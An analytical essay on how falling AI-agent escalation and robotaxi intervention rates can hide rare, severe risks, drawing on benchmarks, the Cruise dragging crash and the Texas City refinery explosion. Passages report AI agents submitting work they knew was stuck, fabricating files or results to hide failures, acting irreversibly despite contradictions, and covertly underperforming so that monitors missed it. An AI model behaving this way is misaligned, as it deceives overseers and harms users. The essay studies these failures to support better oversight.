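An attentive driver can catch something the software has missed. A system checking itself is a less independent safeguard, because whatever caused its mistake about the road or the code may also have made it confident in its answer.

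### From uncertainty to a request

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) breaks the decision into steps. The system chooses an answer, estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that the answer is right, and compares that estimate with a threshold $\tau$. It asks a person if $\hat{p}$ is below $\tau$ and acts otherwise.

The best threshold depends on two costs. Let a request cost $c_\ell$ in human labour and a wrong action cost $c_w$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, so asking is cheaper when

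$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a wrong action is four times as bad as a request for help, the system should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

This rule requires an accurate $\hat{p}$. A system that overestimates its chances by ten percentage points and uses a 75% threshold behaves like an accurate system with a 65% threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies a similar rule to a small model that can hand work to a stronger one, and proves that the rule's success depends on *calibration*, the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. In robotics, Kim and colleagues describe interventions triggered by uncertainty as still immature.

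### Three causes of the same fall

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 decisions a week. It is 98% likely to be right on 700 of them, 70% on another 200 and 40% on the last 100. A wrong action is four times as bad as a request for help, so the assistant asks whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right, which happens 300 times a week.

The table shows three possible changes. Engineers could raise the assistant's accuracy on the middle group to 98%. The assistant could stay as accurate as it was but start overestimating its chances of being right by ten points. Or the company could let the assistant act alone with less confidence, lowering the threshold to 65%.

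| | At first | More competent | Overconfident | Higher bar for asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for help | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decisions made alone | 700 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions made alone | 14 | 18 | 74 | 74 |
| Total cost, measured in requests | 356 | 172 | 396 | 396 |

Requests for help fall by two thirds in all three cases, so nobody could work out the cause from the count alone. The cases differ in how often the assistant was wrong when it decided alone, which was 2% of the time in one case and 8% in the other two. To find that out, someone has to check a sample of the decisions that never reached a person.

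Real models differ widely in the accuracy they require before acting without help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. Each model predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers also told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and estimated the stated accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see escalations drop sharply even if the two were equally accurate.

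The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Their escalation rates without the accuracy hint implied self-estimates of average accuracy between 76% and 97%, depending on the model. Their actual averages were between 75% and 80%.

In one comparison, which resembles a product upgrade, the researchers switched on extended thinking for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. It predicted more accurately and escalated less, but it chose correctly between acting and escalating about as often as before (61.9% of cases, compared with 62.0%). When the researchers also told it that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, the figure rose to 78.8%. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact thresholds matter less than how much they varied.

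### What Claude Code asks about

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As complexity increased, the rate of these questions rose faster than the rate of users' interruptions.

That is better than asking at random, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But the company cautions that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before it starts work, could also affect the figures.

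Claude may ask for help twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones and still ask far too little. Suppose it misunderstood 2% of simple tasks and 20% of complex ones, and asked questions on 5% of the simple tasks and 10% of the complex ones. Even if every question on a complex task caught a misunderstanding, Claude would go ahead without asking on half of the complex tasks it misunderstood.

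Most of Claude's reasons for stopping also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for credentials or access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. If Claude picked an approach instead of offering a choice, its stops would fall by about a third with no change in how it handles dangerous commands.

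### Whether agents ask at the right moments

To test whether a system asks for help when it should, researchers need tasks in which they already know where help is necessary. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing a necessary fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

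Models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, and 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. By design, an agent could hardly ever pass without resolving every gap in the information, which makes the drop look large. Two other measures are more useful here: *recall*, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that addressed a real gap.

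On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same precision, 55% and 54%. But GPT-5.3-Codex raised only 14% of the gaps, while Claude raised 61%. Someone who reviewed only the questions would think the two models were equally good at asking, because the 86% of gaps that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't raise wouldn't appear in an escalation log.

Asking more questions doesn't always help, though. On the programming tasks, Claude found 35% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 found 27%, but Claude's precision was half as high. If each useful question resolved one gap, Claude asked about two and a half times as many questions to find 28% more gaps. If Claude had asked fewer questions on these tasks, most of the ones it dropped could have been unhelpful.

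Even when a system notices a problem, it may not ask for help. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out, and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the safe versions and held back correctly on 59.1% of the changed ones. The ability to do a task was nearly unrelated to the ability to recognise when not to do it.

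From one generation to the next, OpenAI's GPT-5 models and DeepSeek's models got better at acting but worse at holding back, while Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back. Fewer escalations from the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models would therefore reflect both greater skill and weaker restraint.

When the warning sign came up during the task, 74% of the agents that wrongly went ahead had already received it in a tool's output, so their failures weren't mainly due to hidden information. On one travel task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

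How often a model asks also depends on the test. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one form, the model saw a proposed action and judged whether to go ahead, ask or refuse. In the other, it did the task itself with software tools. All ten models asked less often when they did the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from asking in 47.5% of its judgements to asking in 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks.

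Several things differed between the two forms, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unknown. But a company that estimates its agent's caution from questions about hypothetical actions could be wrong by a factor of ten. Written rules worked much better. Given a policy that stated when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested followed it with 97–100% accuracy. An escalation rate is easier to interpret under a fixed written rule, because changes in the rate then mostly reflect changes in the work.

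Newer models can ask for clarification more often than older ones. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for asking clarifying questions was 24%, but the newest models at the time, including GPT-5, scored between 62% and 81%. Twelve older models scored under 10%. If the escalation rate rose after an upgrade from one of those older models, the rise could well have been an improvement.

Recent models still ask many of the wrong questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out something they want. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 12% of the time, while the other models asked 5% of the time or less. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

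Models seem to do better when someone tells them to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructed nine models to question a simulated client before building software for 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on a test of how well it understood what the client wanted, and its software passed every check in 67% of the tasks. Because the model had been told to ask, these results don't show whether it would have decided to ask on its own.

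Some researchers now report the quality of agents' questions separately from how often the agents ask them. *SWE-Journey* (2026) found that most coding models ask for input on fewer than 20% of turns, and it also measures whether their questions are relevant. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether a question was necessary.

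### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi's request can lead to two kinds of help. In *remote assistance*, a person advises the driving software, which stays in control. Waymo uses this approach, and Cruise also said that its assistants provided "wayfinding intel" and did not steer, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance.

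Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. Two of the reports mentioned the operator only in the written description, not in the field meant for it. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and its competitor Zoox have filed since 2021 described a remote operator driving. A single assistance rate that combined advice with remote driving would hide this difference, which matters because the help itself can go wrong.

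The best-known dispute over assistance rates concerned Cruise. On 3 November 2023, shortly after the company lost its California permits, The New York Times reported that workers had intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, citing two people familiar with its operations.

Kyle Vogt, by then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments, according to Teslarati. He said the Times's figure referred to how often the cars started an assistance session. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes him as adding that the car resolved many of these sessions before a person had looked at anything, because it often asked for help in advance. Gizmodo took his reply as largely confirming the Times's report.

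The two sets of figures are compatible. At an assumed average of 10 miles per hour, one session every 2.5 to 5 miles is one every 15 to 30 minutes, and 2–4% of that time is 18 to 72 seconds per session. The disagreement was about what counts as a human intervention, which could be any session the car starts, only those a person looks at, or only those in which the person's answer changes what the car does. Vogt's "many" isn't precise enough to show how far apart these counts were.

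Cruise could have lowered the number of sessions by making its cars wait a few seconds longer before asking for help, even though just as many cars would have needed it.

Staffing figures give a rough check on such claims. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If an assistant helps one car at a time, cars could receive help for at most 5–7% of their driving time on average, which is consistent with Vogt's 2–4%. Waymo has about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, so its limit is 2.3% if the whole fleet is driving and higher if some cars are parked.

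The cars could stay under these ceilings on how much help they receive and still be dangerous. They typically request help when their software is uncertain how to proceed, and can often wait safely for an answer, but nothing prompts a car to request help with a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

### When a low rate becomes the goal

Vogt wrote that Cruise's assistance rate was already low enough that reducing it further wouldn't save much. Other companies have more to gain from lowering theirs. In customer service, for example, managers often judge an automated agent by its *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without reaching a member of staff.

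A chatbot might handle 1,000 conversations a week and pass 300 to staff. If the company then makes the option to speak to a person harder to find, and 100 of those 300 customers give up, containment (the share of conversations not passed to staff) rises from 70% to 80%, although the chatbot has solved no additional problems. The company would notice this only if it also checked whether customers' problems had been solved, or how many customers came back.

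Approval fatigue gives the makers of coding agents a better reason to want fewer requests. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue on behalf of Cursor that asking too often creates its own safety problem. A lower rate can mean better oversight if a company removes only the pointless requests, but the company would need evidence about which requests it had removed.

Developers can also change the threshold through training, without anyone setting it explicitly. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If a question has probability $p$ of being useful, its expected reward is

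$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p)$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 25%. With a penalty of 0.9 instead, a question would be worth asking only when $p$ was above 75%. A model trained that way would probably ask much less, and its developers might take the silence for competence. (This leaves out a second reward, paid at the end of each task for the share of gaps found.)

With the original reward, the trained model asked about more of the gaps and wasted fewer questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so asking well appears to be a skill that models can learn. The danger comes from penalising questions without rewarding the useful ones. According to Trinh and colleagues, most agent benchmarks already come close to this, because they score only the finished work. An agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that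 asks.

### Learning from the errors people catch

A similar problem arises when developers train a system on its errors, because they can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Suppose a system makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers caught it.

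| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors | 100 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 110 | 85 |
| Share of errors caught | 45% | 23% |

The system has improved and makes 110 errors instead of 200. But the number of errors caught has fallen by 72%, and the number missed by only 23%. The reviewers haven't changed, but most of the remaining errors are of the kind they tend to miss, as with the automatic monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation.

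The example assumes that training only removes errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a model learns which failures its users are likely to detect. An agent that could predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide its failures. They cite research in which agents hid their failures from users, for example by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. Training that penalised only the failures people noticed could reinforce this behaviour, and complaints would fall as it spread.

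Automated monitors can also miss problems, so few flags need not mean few problems. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly failed to catch a model covertly doing poor work.

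## From frequent interventions to rare disasters

If overseers noticed every hazard and companies recorded every takeover, a falling intervention rate would show that hazards had become rarer. But it would still be a poor guide to deaths if most of the hazards that disappeared would never have killed anyone.

Imagine a test car with two kinds of fault. It merges awkwardly 1,000 times per million miles, and one in 10,000 of these merges would end in a severe crash if no driver intervened. It also fails to recognise a person in its path twice per million miles, and half of these failures would end in a severe crash. Without a driver, the car would therefore have 1.1 severe crashes per million miles. If engineers fix 90% of the awkward merges, total faults fall from 1,002 to 102 per million miles, or by 90%, but severe crashes without a driver would fall only from 1.1 to 1.01, or by 8%.

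Engineers tend to meet frequent faults first, so intervention rates can plausibly fall while rare faults remain. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed the first Californian disengagement reports and found that the companies with the highest disengagement rates improved the most per mile driven. They suggest that some of the faults fixed were easy. At most companies the median car improved, in some cases tenfold, but the differences between cars grew, and they concluded that worst-case performance had not improved. Waymo was an exception.

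### The accident triangle

The idea that minor and severe accidents decline together comes from factory safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio is fixed, an employer who halves the minor accidents also halves the major ones, and can track the major ones by counting the minor ones.

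Heinrich's ratio described 330 accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. Someone who slips on a wet floor 330 times may well break a hip once. But managers have often applied the triangle to whole sites, where the count at the bottom mixes slips with cuts and strains, and the disaster at the top may be an explosion. They can learn very little from the number of slips about whether a tank will overflow.

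An intervention rate mixes causes in the same way. It counts takeovers for hesitant merges, blocked lanes and missed pedestrians together, and the most common kind makes up most of the total.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit and pumped far too much liquid into a tower, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed and escaped through a vent stack directly into the air. Its vapour caught fire near trailers that contractors used as offices.

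The refinery's injury rate for 2004 had been among the lowest in its history. In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded that relying on this rate had given BP a false picture of *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP had cut spending at the refinery and was running equipment until it failed. A second inquiry, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, looked at all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had measured process safety mainly by injury rates, and that this had significantly hindered its view of the risks.

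The low injury rate may have been accurate. A company can prevent falls and cuts with handrails, gloves and stricter rules, but these measures don't repair a level gauge. So injuries could fall while worn equipment made an explosion more likely.

An injury at a refinery is harm that has already happened, whereas an intervention in a car usually prevents harm. But in both cases, people infer the risk of a rare event from the rate of a frequent one with a different cause.

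### Warnings with the same cause

Texas City is also a good argument for studying near misses. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, and the tower had overfilled during most earlier start-ups. BP did not investigate these events. They were much better warnings than the injury rate, because they involved the same equipment failing in the same way.

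In a 2004 study of British railways, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf distinguished the claim that minor and major events occur in a fixed ratio from the claim that they have the same causes. People often confuse the two, but the second can be true without the first. Wright and van der Schaaf sorted incidents by 21 types of cause and compared near misses, incidents with damage, and incidents with injuries or deaths. Only three of the 21 causes accounted for significantly different shares of the incidents in the three groups.

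They called this qualified support for common causes. The categories were broad, which makes a match easier to find, and a train driver's lapse of attention is more obviously linked to a crash than a cut finger is to a refinery fire. But the finding is still evidence that near misses can be informative about severe accidents.

Some disengagements are clearly safety-critical. Dixit and colleagues report that Google simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over in 69 cases where they did so for safety. In 13 of them (19%), the car would have hit something. Google classed the other 56 as safety-critical too, because they involved tasks such as reading traffic lights or yielding to pedestrians and cyclists. Without a test driver to take over, a car that fails to yield could kill someone.

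Waymo later extended this approach. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and describes every contact the cars had, along with every contact that simulations predicted would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Readers can judge each event by its cause and likely severity, which they could not do from a rate alone.

### Crashes per disengagement

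Researchers have also tried to link disengagements to crashes with a single ratio, which would be a new form of the accident triangle. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* reports an average of one accident per 178 disengagements in the Californian data up to January 2017. The figure appears to come from *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018).

Other studies give quite different ratios of disengagements to accidents. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) lists 5,326 disengagements and 26 accidents, while Banerjee and colleagues list 5,328 and 42. A later study by Boggs and colleagues, cited in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, covers 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes.

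| Data | Disengagements | Accidents | Disengagements per accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favarò and colleagues, 2017 | 5,326 | 26 | 205 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 5,328 | 42 | 127 |
| Boggs and colleagues | 159,840 | 124 | 1,289 |

The first two rows are based on almost the same disengagements. They differ because Banerjee and colleagues count 12 more accidents for Cruise, three more for Waymo and one more for Uber. Their ratio also varies by company, from 18 disengagements per accident at Waymo to 572 at Delphi, which had only one accident.

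A ratio of one in 178 doesn't mean that one disengagement in 178 leads to an accident. In the table of 26 accidents that Favarò and colleagues compiled, the driver had switched off the automated mode before the collision in only six. The car was still driving itself in 16, and a person had been driving all along in the other four. The system never disengaged itself before a collision. Most of the accidents were low-speed collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The test car was not at fault in 22 of the 26, and only two involved injuries. Even a stable ratio would therefore have been better evidence about minor collisions than about fatal ones.

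The ratio can also change quickly as the software changes. The figures that Banerjee and colleagues give for Waymo cover two consecutive reports.

| Waymo | First report | Second report | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles | 424,332 | 635,868 | +50% |
| Disengagements | 341 | 123 | −64% |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.80 | 0.19 | −76% |
| Accidents | 9 | 16 | +78% |
| Accidents per million miles | 21 | 25 | +19% |
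| Disengagements per accident | 38 | 8 | −80% |

If accidents per mile had fallen by the same proportion as disengagements per mile, Waymo would have had about three accidents in the second period instead of 16. With counts this small, chance could easily explain the 19% rise in the accident rate, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between three and 16.

This doesn't show that Waymo's cars had become more dangerous. If other drivers run into test cars at a steady rate per mile, better software will reduce disengagements but have little effect on those collisions. Still, anyone who had applied the first period's ratio to the second would have expected three accidents. The ratio also doesn't always move in the same direction. Boggs and colleagues found a much higher figure, perhaps partly because some companies recorded far more of their disengagements.

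The link between disengagements and accidents no longer holds once the driver is removed. The one in 178 figure covers only accidents that happened with a driver on board, and leaves out those the driver prevented. In Google's simulations, about one in five safety takeovers would have ended in a collision without the driver. That share is more than 30 times as high, though the comparison is rough because the simulations left out disengagements that the system started. Removing the driver also removes the main source of recorded disengagements, since test drivers started 80% of those in the Californian data up to 2020, according to a study cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*.

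### Cruise's best year

Cruise's disengagement record improved for years. It reported one disengagement every 12,221 miles in 2019, according to Claims Journal, and one every 28,520 miles in 2020. In a company post quoted by The Robot Report, Cruise said it had gone more than 60,000 miles between reportable disengagements in the second half of 2020, with none in the last three months. For 2022 it reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a driver on board, or one every 96,000 miles, which was the best rate in California.

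Cruise's leaders disagreed about the value of such figures. Kyle Vogt wrote in 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. A year later, Cruise's head of government affairs wrote that the company was proud of its improved disengagement rate, according to Detroit News.

Cruise's cars also drove 590,000 miles without a driver in 2022 and had 15 collisions, or about one every 40,000 miles, according to IDTechEx figures in IoT M2M Council's *Autonomous vehicles may soon be safer than humans*. At one accident per 178 disengagements, Cruise's disengagement rate under supervision would have predicted about 0.03 collisions over that distance. Many of the 15 were probably minor, and some may have been other drivers' fault, but the prediction is still more than 400 times too low.

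### The crash of 2 October 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened the following year, using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

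The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when the software detected that a wheel was slipping, but the software did not recognise that a person was underneath. Remote staff connected only when the car was already pulling over. She was critically injured, according to *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* (Krisher, 2023).

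Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and to stay put after others. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the problem could arise when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars.

The affected software dated back to 26 October 2021, so Cruise's driverless cars had the defect throughout the year in which its test fleet had the state's best disengagement rate.

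After three weeks of reviewing past driving and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such events occur at random, at an average of one every $M$ miles, the chance of meeting at least one in $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-m/M}$$

With $m$ at 863,000, the chance is about 8% if $M$ is 10 million and about 1% if it is 100 million. Cruise's test drivers were therefore very likely to finish the year without encountering the problem, however attentive they were. Even if $M$ is 10 million, they would have needed nearly 12 years at that year's mileage to encounter it once on average.

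Even if every occurrence of the defect had led to a disengagement, it would have added at most 0.09 to the expected count of nine. Cruise could have removed the defect, or introduced another just as bad, and the published figure would have changed by 1% or less.

A risk of that size still matters. Dixit and colleagues give a rate of one death per 108 million miles for ordinary driving in California. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the comparison doesn't show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers. But the risk came from a single defect, and the cars may have had others.

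The estimate could also be too optimistic. Cruise made it after the crash, largely from simulations, and had an interest in a low number. Its cars drove about 2.65 million driverless test miles in 2022 and 2023, according to combined figures from IDTechEx and The Robot Report. The chance of such a crash in that distance was about 23% at the highest crash rate in Cruise's range and 3% at the lowest. One crash isn't enough to establish the rate, and including miles driven under deployment permits would raise both percentages, but a crash this early is evidence for the higher rate.

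A test driver whose car has just hit someone will presumably take over, so supervised testing also seldom shows what the software would do next. The routine that dragged the pedestrian therefore mattered mainly when no driver was there. The investigation Cruise commissioned accepted that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

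Koopman's reconstruction also gives reason to doubt that the accident was entirely a freak event. The Cruise car sped up by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software had the information to predict that the Nissan might hit her, but did not account for this. When she entered the car's lane for the second time, braking at once would have avoided her completely, but the car sped up slightly. The investigators found no hardware or software failure that caused any of this.

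Speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk could happen on an ordinary day, and the prediction would nearly always turn out right, so a test driver might see no reason to step in. A reviewer who searched the recordings for that behaviour could have found it long before it contributed to an injury, just as BP could have learned from the overfilled tower. There may well have been warnings with the same cause as part of the accident, but a count of nine disengagements was the wrong way to find them.

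Cruise's low rate may have accurately indicated that its cars coped well with everyday traffic. When the California DMV published the 2023 figures, it warned that they were not meant to support broad conclusions about a company's technology.

### The few actions an agent can't undo

With AI agents, the few dangerous events are even easier to miss in an average, because most of what agents do is harmless. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. Errors in the other 99.2% can still do harm, but people can usually correct them.

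Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible, and people intervene on every wrong action and no others. At first, 5% of both the reversible and irreversible actions are wrong, so people intervene 500 times. In the next version, only 2% of the reversible actions are wrong, but 10% of the irreversible ones are. Interventions fall by 59%, to about 206, although the agent now attempts twice as many irreversible mistakes. Even if all 80 irreversible actions were wrong, the total would be about 278, still 44% lower than at first.

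The 0.8% is only a proxy for the share of actions that could cause severe harm. That share is probably smaller, and even harder to see in an average, because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. Some severe harms could also come from a series of steps that each look reversible, which a sample of single calls can't reveal.

Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, they can affect a large share of sessions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions in a session would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some sessions contain many and most contain none. An average per action or per session would not show where they occur.

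Anthropic also found that 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure doesn't show how closely people supervised the irreversible calls, which make up less than 1% of the total. People could have been involved in all of them or none without noticeably changing the 73%.

Besides the overall average, the study compared the mean risk scores of groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10, and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8. The highest-scoring group, at 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing access keys, though Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out any group with too few actions or customers, so a dangerous use adopted by only a handful of customers would not appear.

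## How much evidence a bound on catastrophic risk needs

A falling intervention rate is only a trend, while a claim of safety needs an upper bound on the current risk. A company could go from one intervention every 100 miles to one every 10,000 and still not know whether its cars would kill someone every million miles or every billion. Another company, whose intervention rate hadn't changed in years, would have strong evidence of safety if its cars had driven a billion miles without a driver and killed nobody.

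### The rule of three

The simplest bound comes from a record with no catastrophes in it. Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe in one trial, where a trial can be a mile, a session or an action. If the trials are independent and $p$ is the same in all of them, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

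$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the system would pass all 1,000 trials less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

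Interventions don't appear in the formula, but they affect what it bounds. A clean record with a test driver on board bounds only the supervised risk. If the driver catches 99 of every 100 hazards, as in the earlier example, the bound for the same cars without a driver would be a hundred times higher.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

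The same formula gives much shorter distances for less severe outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances because they assume no deaths. If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, and the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a human-level death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

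*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such calculations by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The figure of 275 million miles comes from the exact formula above, so it isn't affected. The criticism does apply to RAND's calculation that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. But at the improved rate a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance, which is enough for the normal distribution to work reasonably well.

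Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye set a stricter target of one death per billion hours, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. They estimated that testing a car against this target would take roughly 30 billion miles, which is a billion hours at 30 mph. But a car with exactly the target death rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a death. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that a car meets the target requires about 90 billion miles without a death.

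### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If accurate, that record puts an upper bound of about one per 127,000 miles on the rate of notable incidents. Human drivers average about one reported crash per 526,000 miles and one death per 92 million miles.

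The record is therefore compatible with cars that are much worse than human drivers. If Tesla's cars killed people a hundred times as often as human drivers do, they would still have had about a two in three chance of driving 380,000 miles without a death. The test was far too short to rule out such a high death rate, although it doesn't suggest that the rate is that high.

How informative the bound is also depends on what Tesla means by "notable". Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that government documents had recorded at least 17 robotaxi incidents by May. Some or all of these may have happened with a human monitor in the car, and those wouldn't contradict Tesla's statement.

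By early September the total had reached a million unsupervised miles. If there had been no notable incidents over that distance, the bound would have tightened to one per 334,000 miles, still short of the human rate for reported crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes, though not necessarily notable incidents, in the first two months of Tesla's newer Cybercab service.

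### Ten million actions without a catastrophe

An AI agent can build up trials much faster than a car, but acting faster also means that the same risk per action leads to a catastrophe sooner. If reviewers check 10 million of an agent's actions and find no catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is about 3 in 10 million actions. Popular agents may take a billion actions in a short time, which at that rate would cause about 300 catastrophes on average. The true number could well be zero, but 10 million checked actions are too few to show that.

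Reviewers also have to recognise the catastrophes they see. If they would recognise only half, the bound doubles, and the next billion actions could include 600 catastrophes.

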